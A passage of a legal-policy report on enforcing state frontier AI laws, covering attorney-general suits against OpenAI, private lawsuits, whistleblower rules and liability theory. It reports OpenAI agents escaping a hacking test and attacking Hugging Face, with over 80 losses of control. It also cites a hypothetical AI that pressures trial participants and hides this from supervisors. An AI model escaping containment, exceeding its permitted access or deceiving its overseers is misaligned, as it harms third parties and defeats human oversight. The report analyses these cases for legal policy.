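Attorneys general relied on consumer-protection and other general laws when they responded to the July attack. On 3 August, the Republican attorneys general of 15 states warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company might have violated state and federal consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to keep 11 categories of documents and to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were under control. None of the 15 states has a frontier safety law that would let the attorney general penalise a developer for breaking its own framework.

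California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

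California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

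OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta's allegations that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards are close to what SB 53 punishes. He could perhaps use an SB 53 violation to support the unfair competition claim.

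Under the older laws, Bonta can ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for. He also doesn't have to show that a model took more than 10^26 operations to train or that an incident met a narrow definition. But he does have to show that a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and the July attack mainly hit a few companies. He will probably have to persuade the court that the continuing risk of further escapes threatens the public as a whole. California's courts have read nuisance law broadly before, for instance against companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers.

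Florida sued OpenAI and Altman earlier, on 1 June, over harms from ChatGPT. Attorney General James Uthmeier called it the first state-led suit against the company, according to Fortune (2026). The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law and on common-law claims. It asks for an injunction and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which the frontier laws' penalty sections don't allow.

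So far, attorneys general have done more about frontier AI with old laws than with new ones. But the documents SB 53 requires give them a public record of what a developer promised, which could help prove deception under any law. No court has yet ruled on the merits of the California or Florida suit, so it isn't clear how far the older laws reach.

### Is one enforcer enough?

Colorado's meagre budget for its AI act makes staffing the most obvious worry, but California is much better placed. Bonta's complaint names eight lawyers besides himself, and in February he told Reuters that he was building an AI oversight programme, according to The Criterion AI. The frontier laws apply to perhaps a dozen companies, so a small team could realistically read every framework and transparency report.

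The harder problem is paying for a long case. If eight lawyers each cost the state $200,000 a year, the total would be $1.6 million a year, more than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. An attorney general who can choose between laws therefore has good reason to prefer one that allows larger penalties or an injunction. Illinois puts penalties under its act into a fund for the attorney general's office. That could help pay for later cases, but it also gives the office a reason to prefer settlements that bring in money over ones that change how a company behaves.

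Attorneys general are also short of expertise. Few state lawyers can judge whether a model could run a cyberattack unaided, and the companies employ many of the people who can. An attorney general can hire outside experts. For most violations, the office needs to check only whether the company published a document, sent a report or ran a test that it had promised, not how dangerous the model is. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was harder because OpenAI's promise depended on a technical judgment.

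A lack of access to information may be a bigger obstacle for attorneys general than a lack of expertise. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is true, even the best-resourced attorney general of the three struggled to get basic facts from a company under investigation. Illinois's audits may help, though the state's attorney general normally receives only a redacted report.

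Attorneys general in all three states are elected, so they may put a dramatic hack ahead of a missing safety test because it draws more attention. Bonta's record so far fits that concern, since he sued within four months of the Hugging Face attack but has announced nothing about GPT-5.3-Codex. However, two episodes are little evidence, and the attack was more serious. Elections can also push officials to act, and that pressure seems to affect both parties, since Republicans in 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI weeks before Bonta announced his formal investigation.

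The strongest objection is that if the attorney general decides not to sue for a penalty under SB 53, nobody else in California can. He doesn't have to give reasons, and outsiders may never learn whether he looked into a complaint. He may also have other dealings with the company. Bonta had earlier reached an agreement with OpenAI that allowed it to restructure as a for-profit business. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged him to reopen it, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Despite the agreement, he sued six months later.

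Supporters of exclusive enforcement can argue that a single enforcer gives companies one interpretation of a new law and keeps weak cases from setting bad precedents. The frontier laws will also have three enforcers from January 2027. If California's attorney general does not act on a broken promise, New York's can sue over the same framework, and Illinois's will be able to do so from 2028. This is a safeguard against violations by large developers, which operate in all three states.

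From 1 January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's attorney general to send the legislature a yearly anonymised summary of the reports he has reviewed from developers' employees. The law doesn't require him to disclose whether he acted on any of them.

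## Which private lawsuits remain possible

The attorney general's monopoly covers only the frontier laws' civil penalties. An injured person, a customer or a dismissed employee can still sue a developer under other laws, and a developer that breaks a frontier law may make such a suit easier to win. Arguments about private lawsuits often run together five different things:

- A private right of action lets someone sue over the violation itself. California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, contains one. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, a person who suffers an actual injury can claim $1,000 per violation, or their full losses if those are greater.
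- An ordinary injury claim rests on older law, usually negligence. The plaintiff (the person suing) must prove that the developer's carelessness hurt them, and can use the violation as evidence of that carelessness.
- A consumer-law claim treats the violation as an unlawful or deceptive business practice.
- A retaliation suit lets an employee sue an employer for punishing them because they reported a danger or a violation.
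- Immunity protects a company from liability even if it was careless. None of the three frontier laws grants it.

### What the texts rule out

Section 1427 of the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), provides that nothing in the act creates a private right of action "associated with violations of this article". Section 25 of the Illinois act is almost identical. California's SB 53 has no such clause, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out. It provides only that nobody but the attorney general may recover the civil penalty.

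| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express denial of a private right of action | No | Yes | Yes |
| Savings clause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retaliation suit under the act itself | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Immunity for developers | No | No | No |

California's SB 53 doesn't say whether the public can sue, so people probably can't sue over a violation itself. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the state's supreme court refused to let a card dealer sue under a statute on tips because the legislature had not clearly intended to allow private suits. SB 53 expressly allows employees to sue, which suggests that legislators meant to give nobody else that right. The law's silence matters more for consumer claims.

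In New York and Illinois, the denial clause stops a court from inferring a new right to sue. A developer might argue that it also bars a negligence case that cites the developer's breach of its safety framework, since that case is "associated with" a violation. The savings clauses are a good answer to this argument, because both acts preserve "rights or remedies under existing law" and negligence law long predates them.

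New York's act also preserves a large frontier developer's ability to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm, a defence already available in most injury cases. Under the version that Hochul signed in December 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), harm inflicted by another person counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The 2026 amendment dropped that test.

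California's AB 316 (text on CalMatters) bars a developer from defending itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame other people. In New York, a developer could try to argue that the model's own unexpected behaviour was the responsible "factor".

### How courts have treated injury claims

The best-known injury suits against AI developers concern chatbots and suicide, not catastrophic risk, and rely on general law. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including negligence and product liability. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The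 parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They alleged, among other things, that the company had rushed its safety testing to release a model sooner. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. That defence illustrates a difficulty for anyone suing over skipped tests, who must prove both that the company should have run the tests and that they would have prevented the harm.

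Plaintiffs also need to show what a careful developer would have done. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT invented a lawsuit that accused him of embezzlement. He lost in May 2025, partly because he offered no evidence of the precautions a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have taken. A published safety framework could help supply such evidence in later cases, because it records precautions the developer itself considered appropriate.

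Many victims of a large accident would still be unable to sue for negligence. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak couldn't sue for negligence if they had lost only income. The same rule would probably bar a claim by a shop that lost a week's sales because an AI agent had disabled its bank's payment system.

### One patient in three states

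Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework that staff will watch every test of its agents' hacking skills and stop any agent that leaves the test environment. In March 2028 it runs a test overnight with nobody watching. An agent escapes and disables a hospital's medication records. As a result, a patient receives the wrong dose and suffers permanent kidney damage. She has $300,000 in medical bills and lost wages. A jury values her pain and suffering at another $500,000, and finds the developer 70% at fault and the hospital, which kept no backup records, 30%.

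The patient can't sue for the violation itself in any of the three states. Product liability probably won't help either, because the developer hadn't sold or released the model. She has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result.

In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the rule. Section 669 of the state's Evidence Code could also help her. It presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a statute and causes the kind of injury the statute is meant to prevent, to the kind of person it is meant to protect. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so the unwatched test broke the statute.

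The developer would reply that frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes with more than 50 casualties, not an injury to one patient. The plaintiff could answer that SB 53 counts a loss of control that injures even one person as a critical safety incident. A court could accept either argument. If she lost this argument, she could still show the jury the framework as evidence that the developer knew of the danger and had a precaution available. AB 316 would prevent the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy.

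In New York, she may have more trouble establishing a duty of care. The state's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) that gun makers owed no such duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers had little control over the criminals. The patient's case is stronger because the developer itself was running the agent. New York courts often treat the breach of a specific statutory duty as negligence in itself. But some federal judges applying New York law have refused to do so when the statute allows no private suits, and the developer could cite the RAISE Act's denial clause to make that argument.

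Illinois law is more helpful to her. There, breaking a statute that protects life or property is prima facie evidence of negligence, which can support a verdict unless the defendant rebuts it. The state's supreme court relied on this rule in *Abbasi v. Paraskevoulakos* (1999), a lead-poisoning case. The court saw no need to infer a private right of action because the injured child could already use the violation as evidence of negligence.

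In Illinois, the duty to publish and follow a framework doesn't begin until 1 January 2028. If the test had gone wrong in 2027, the patient could have shown the jury the framework that the developer published for California, but she couldn't have claimed that the developer broke Illinois law by ignoring it.

The states would also divide the damages differently. In California, the developer could owe all $300,000 of her financial losses but only its 70% share of the $500,000 for pain and suffering, for a total of $650,000. A defendant can generally owe the full $800,000 in New York if it is more than 50% at fault, and in Illinois if it is at least 25% at fault. In New York, blaming the hospital would therefore save the developer money only if the jury cut the developer's share to half or less, or decided that the developer hadn't caused the injury.

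In each state, the patient could demand internal records during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant documents. The frontier laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that exemption alone wouldn't stop her from getting the developer's own copies.

### Borrowing SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Bonta cited it against OpenAI, but private plaintiffs can also sue under it. Under the borrowing doctrine, a breach of almost any other law counts as an unlawful practice and becomes a separate ground for a lawsuit.

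No court appears to have decided whether private plaintiffs can borrow SB 53 in this way, but the precedents favour them. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), California's supreme court allowed a private suit based on a criminal ban on selling cigarettes to minors, although the ban gave private people no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court let customers borrow a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed that law's private right of action. To prevent such suits, a legislature has to bar them rather than merely fail to authorise them.

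SB 53 doesn't seem to bar private plaintiffs from using a violation of it as the basis for a suit under another law. Its exclusivity clause covers only the "civil penalty described in this section", which a private plaintiff wouldn't be seeking. California's legislature blocked such suits explicitly in the Consumer Privacy Act, which provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no such provision. A developer could argue that the legislature wanted one expert enforcer and that private suits would defeat this purpose, but the text gives that argument little support.

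The harder problem is finding someone who qualifies to sue. Proposition 64, which California voters approved in 2004, requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. A court can order a company to stop the practice or give back money, but it can't award damages. The injured patient would gain little because she paid her medical bills to the hospital, so the developer has no money of hers to return.

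A paying customer is better placed to sue. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), shoppers said they bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label, and the court held that they had lost money even though the locks worked. Someone who paid $20 a month for a chatbot because the developer promised outside safety tests could make the same argument if the developer skipped them. She would have to show that she relied on the promise, and few people read a safety framework before subscribing. After six months she could recover at most the $120 she paid, and probably less because she used the service.

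An injunction could matter much more, because it might force the developer to run the tests. In a class action, refunds of $5 to each of a million subscribers would total five times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Many companies try to prevent class actions by requiring customers to take disputes to individual arbitration. But under *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), a company's terms can't take away customers' right to seek an injunction that protects the public.

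Advocacy groups may also be able to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the lost-money requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it doesn't count work on the lawsuit. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, could try to sue on this basis.

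District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law and seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If they can base these suits on violations of SB 53, they can act, as Attorney General Rob Bonta can, when a developer violates its own safety framework.

New York's consumer law is less useful for this purpose. It lets people sue over deceptive practices for their losses or $50, whichever is greater. But in *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), the state's highest court held that a company's violation of a different business statute was not by itself deceptive. A New York subscriber would have to show that the developer misled customers about its testing, not just that it violated the RAISE Act.

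### Employees who sue over retaliation

SB 53 lets one group of private individuals sue, under what Latham & Watkins describes as a private right of action for whistleblowers. These "covered employees", whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

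Suppose a safety tester tells her manager that the company skipped a promised test, and two weeks later the company dismisses her in a round of layoffs. Under the California Legislature's text, her case would run as follows:

1. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. It need not have been the main reason.
2. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.
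3. While the case continues, she can ask for an injunction, such as an order to give her job back. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.
4. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her attorney's fees.

Her colleagues outside the safety team must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report lawbreaking, including violations of SB 53. An engineer who warned of a danger that broke no law might have no protection, however serious the danger.

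Illinois's SB 315 copies the ban on retaliation in California's SB 53 but not the means of enforcing it. It has no special burden of proof, injunction or attorney's fees for employees, and its denial of a private right of action applies to the whole act. A dismissed employee would therefore probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 preserves. That statute allows claims for reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. Since 2025 it has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as reports of lawbreaking, so Illinois employees have much of the protection that SB 53 offers.

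Law firms' summaries disagree about whether whistleblowers can sue under New York's RAISE Act. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* says they can, under the act's employment provisions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendment removed those provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine and Davis Polk also describe the final act as having no whistleblower protections.

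The version of the bill first introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, listed a section on employees' rights, but the version that Hochul signed in December 2025 did not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that legislators had already removed the section, so the 2026 amendment could not have deleted it. Kilpatrick's summary cites an earlier print of the bill, which may explain the mistake.

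New York employees can still sue under section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects people who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The text reprinted by the New York State Senate defines an employee as someone who works for pay under an employer's control, and since 2022 the section has also covered former employees and many independent contractors. An outside expert whom a developer hired to attack its model might therefore have better protection under section 740 than under SB 53, which covers only employees.

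### Bills to shield developers

Lawmakers in Illinois and California have considered giving developers immunity. Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human involvement. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report.

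The threshold was perverse because a developer whose carelessness seriously injured 100 people might have owed them nothing, but would have remained liable to all of them if it had injured only 99. The bill would mostly have hurt victims of companies that followed weak protocols, since a developer that ignored its protocol before release would normally have lost the immunity. Even the publication requirements would not have applied to a model that the developer didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

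OpenAI supported SB 3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, took the opposite approach, proposing product liability rules for AI systems. SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists three extensions of the committee deadline before the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the same week senators were rewriting SB 315.

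California's SB 813, now a law on voluntary audits, also began as a bill to shield AI developers from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI systems. A developer could then have defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct, by showing that its system was certified when the injury happened. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield" and objected that immunity weakens companies' reasons to be careful and leaves victims to bear losses that aren't their fault. They also pointed out that the organisation sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

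Legislators next replaced the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters. The presumption was much weaker, because a plaintiff could have overcome it by proving carelessness, which negligence plaintiffs have to do anyway. It also wouldn't have defeated a strict product liability claim, which doesn't depend on whether the developer was careful.

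Legislators later deleted the presumption too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis from July, lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions. The final act treats an audit only as evidence. That evidence could hurt the company that paid for the audit if the auditor had warned of the fault that later injured someone.

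## The case for and against a private right of action

People who suffer an injury can already sue AI developers under older law. The remaining dispute is whether private people should be able to sue a developer over a violation itself, such as skipping a promised test or hiding an incident. In privacy law, EFF and EPIC have long wanted statutes to include private rights of action, and the US Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet have long opposed them.

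There has been less debate about a private right of action for frontier AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. None removed a right for the public to sue, so legislators don't seem to have given one up as a concession.

### The argument for private suits

Supporters of private enforcement usually rely on four premises:

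1. Attorneys general bring few cases, so many violations go unpunished.
2. Victims need compensation, and civil penalties go to the state.
3. Lawsuits force companies to hand over documents that the public would otherwise never see.
4. Private people can sue no matter who holds office.

Nobody has publicly penalised a developer under SB 53 in its first eleven months, and Texas had a biometric privacy law for more than a decade before its attorney general first sued under it. But when a law covers perhaps a dozen companies, a low number of cases might simply mean that they mostly obey it. A serious complaint that produces no result, such as the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, is better evidence of weak enforcement.

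The need for compensation is a weak reason to add private suits to the frontier laws. Someone injured by an escaped AI agent can already sue for negligence, and a private right would mainly spare her from proving carelessness and perhaps cover her legal fees. Most violations of these laws leave no victim to compensate. Compensation is a much stronger reason for private suits under general AI laws. A Colorado job applicant who never receives the explanation required by state law has lost something useful, but it has no market price, and she probably can't recover anything for it under older law.

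Private suits are better at filling in the details of a known scandal than at finding an unknown one. Discovery can expose what companies hide, as when lawsuits by states and smokers brought out millions of pages of tobacco companies' internal documents. But a private plaintiff normally gets documents only after persuading a judge that her complaint states a plausible case, which is hard if the violation is secret. An attorney general can subpoena a company before suing. Private cases also tend to settle before trial, often with the documents still under a confidentiality order.

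The most durable advantage of a private right of action is that people can sue no matter who holds office. The frontier AI laws have a partial substitute, since three attorneys general can police largely the same conduct and one can act if another does not. But all three are currently Democrats and may well share priorities.

### The argument against

Opponents have four premises of their own:

1. Most violations of a disclosure law injure nobody in particular.
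2. Plaintiffs' lawyers earn their fees from settlements, so they pursue the cases that pay best rather than those that matter most for safety.
3. Courts in different states would interpret similar duties differently and make the patchwork worse.
4. Developers who fear lawsuits will disclose less.

Opponents are largely right about injury. If a developer sends the state its quarterly risk summary a month late, no member of the public is worse off than any other. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people need a concrete harm to claim damages in federal court, even if a statute gives them a right to sue. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, but only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to businesses could claim damages for that error.

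State courts can set their own rules on who may sue, so a state legislature could let people sue without an injury and award each of them a fixed sum. The amounts would then be unrelated to the harm. At $1,000 for each of California's 39 million residents, one late summary would cost $39 billion, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million today. A legislature could avoid this by letting private plaintiffs seek only a compliance order and their legal costs.

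The worry about lawyers' incentives is also fair, but it applies to state cases too. Texas brought its biometric case against Meta with outside law firms whose fees depended on winning. Judges must also approve class settlements. When Facebook offered $550 million to settle an Illinois biometric case, the judge wouldn't accept it, and the company added $100 million. But judges will find it harder to tell whether a settlement's safety terms are any good than whether it pays enough.

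Private suits would probably produce more differences between states because there would be more cases. But courts have to interpret the laws whoever sues, and three attorneys general can also argue for three different readings. Much of the uncertainty comes from how the laws are drafted. For example, none of the frontier laws defines what counts as a single violation, and legislators could fix that before anyone sues.

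The evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits encourages disclosure comes from company finance, and it is mixed. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from shareholder suits over forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology companies published more forecasts in the year after the change, which suggests that fear of suits had discouraged them. But Douglas Skinner found in 1994 that companies with very bad earnings news often announced it early, and he argued that they did so partly to avoid being sued for hiding it.

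If AI developers behave the same way, the threat of private suits over broken promises would give them another reason to keep their safety frameworks vague, since a framework is mostly a set of promises. The threat of suits over concealed incidents, however, might lead them to report more incidents. A legislature that wanted some private enforcement would therefore do better to allow suits over lies and concealment than over every departure from a framework.

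### When liability works and when regulation does

Economists treat lawsuits and safety rules as two ways of making companies careful. Liability makes a company pay after it causes harm, while regulation sets requirements beforehand. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability "America's current default governance mechanism for frontier AI development", since it applies to at least some harms without any new statute.

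*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), the classic comparison, identifies four factors that should decide between liability and regulation. The last column of the table applies these factors to AI catastrophes.

| Factor | Liability works better when | For AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risk better than officials do | Favours liability |
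| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for all the harm they cause | Favours regulation for the largest harms |
| Chance of a suit | Victims can identify and sue whoever caused the harm | Favours regulation if the cause is hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Officials would have to check many companies that never cause harm | Unclear, because the laws cover so few companies |

The ability to pay matters most here. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't fully pay what it owes, the subject of Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In simple form, liability gives a developer this reason to be careful:

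*expected cost to the developer = chance of the harm × chance of being held liable × the smaller of the damage and what the developer can pay*

A safety programme that costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 billion to society. If the developer can pay at most $50 billion and has an 80% chance of being held liable, the programme would reduce its expected liability by only $40 million (0.001 × 0.8 × $50 billion). A developer that cared only about its expected legal costs would not buy it.

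Developers' inability to pay damages is hardly a problem at the bottom of the frontier laws' range, where catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's weekly revenue now exceeds that, though it made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thought companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could easily survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but many start-ups could not. His figures predate Anthropic's growth, so he probably overstates that company's financial weakness.

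Trout had earlier treated companies' inability to pay for accidents as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that other pressures matter at least as much. Developers are racing for market share, and a company that pays for safety research can't stop rivals from benefiting. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, but his conclusion weakens the usual argument for it.

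In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators in the model make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak because some companies escape suit or can't pay. In a 1983 working paper, Shavell also argued that the state should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

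This theory supports safety rules for frontier AI, backed by ordinary injury suits. It is less clear about who should enforce the rules. A private suit over a skipped test avoids the judgment-proof problem because it can be brought before any disaster, while the developer can still pay. But a suit by the attorney general has the same advantage. The economic case for adding private enforcers therefore depends on whether they would catch violations that the attorney general misses, and on whether the duties in the frontier laws reduce risk.

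### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants liability to work even for catastrophes that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he first proposed charging developers earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Courts would add punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's losses, to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened.

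Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, illustrates this with an AI system that runs a drug trial. It tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The calculation has four steps:

1. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. Ordinary damages come to $10 million.
2. The jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.
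3. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
4. Each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Under Weil's proposal, the developer would pay for the risk it created, which it can afford to do. The proposal depends on developers knowing the rule in advance, so Weil would prefer that legislatures enact it rather than wait for courts. According to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026), his full framework also includes strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

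Punitive damages on this scale face serious legal obstacles. As Weil acknowledges, courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the victim's losses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten times the losses or more would be constitutional. Nine times the losses in the drug trial would be $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion that Weil's formula requires. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion reflects danger to such people. A state could change the malice rule by statute, but it couldn't change the limits in these two cases because they come from the US Constitution.

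Estimating the risk may be just as hard. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the kind of near miss Weil means, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test but did limited damage. If Hugging Face sued under his rule, one expert might put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01% and another at 1%. Punitive damages would be $100 million under the first estimate and $10 billion under the second.

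Trout (2024) similarly objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that courts' estimates would be improvised and highly variable. He adds that suitable near misses might be hard to find, and that developers might decide good lawyers were a better investment than safety. He proposes instead that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts' risk estimates. The fees would help fund safety research. This would give developers a clearer price in advance, but it relies on a little-tested way of paying experts, including some who work for the developers, to answer honestly.

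Weil reasonably replies that any safety policy depends on an estimate of the size of the risk. A jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed, whereas regulators have to make theirs earlier, with less information.

Weil's reply is less convincing when there are no near misses. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that his method fails if a danger is unlikely to give any warning before a catastrophe. He also concedes, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to reduce catastrophic risk. He proposes higher punitive damages for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also reduce that risk, but the jury would then have to make another difficult estimate.

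Other critics object to making liability so central. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. They worry that court-made law will develop too slowly and that strict liability could hold back innovation. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could greatly raise the cost of insuring against injury, hurting the people it is meant to protect.

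Another model is the federal Price-Anderson Act, under which ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government handles the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes so that they keep looking for ways to reduce it. The disagreement is partly about whether the main purpose of liability is to pay victims or to prevent disasters.

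Weil's proposal doesn't require a private right of action under the frontier laws, because it covers plaintiffs who have been injured and can already sue. A legislature that accepted his reasoning would change the rules on damages in those suits, and could still leave fines for missing documents to the attorney general.

### Two biometric privacy laws

Illinois and Texas provide the best-known comparison of private and public enforcement. Both states restrict companies from collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data without consent. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue, while only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law.

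| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional, or actual losses if higher | Up to $25,000 |
| Lawsuits | Well over a thousand | Two publicly known by May 2025 |
| Facebook (now Meta) | $650 million, approved in 2021 | $1.4 billion, agreed in 2024 |
| Google | $100 million, agreed in 2022 | $1.375 billion, agreed in 2025, which also covered location tracking and private browsing |
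| Who receives the money | Class members and their lawyers | The state, less its outside lawyers' fees |

Lawsuits under the Illinois act multiplied after *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). A theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass, allegedly without the written consent the act requires. The state supreme court held that his mother could sue on his behalf without showing any harm beyond the violation. Many later defendants were ordinary employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint.

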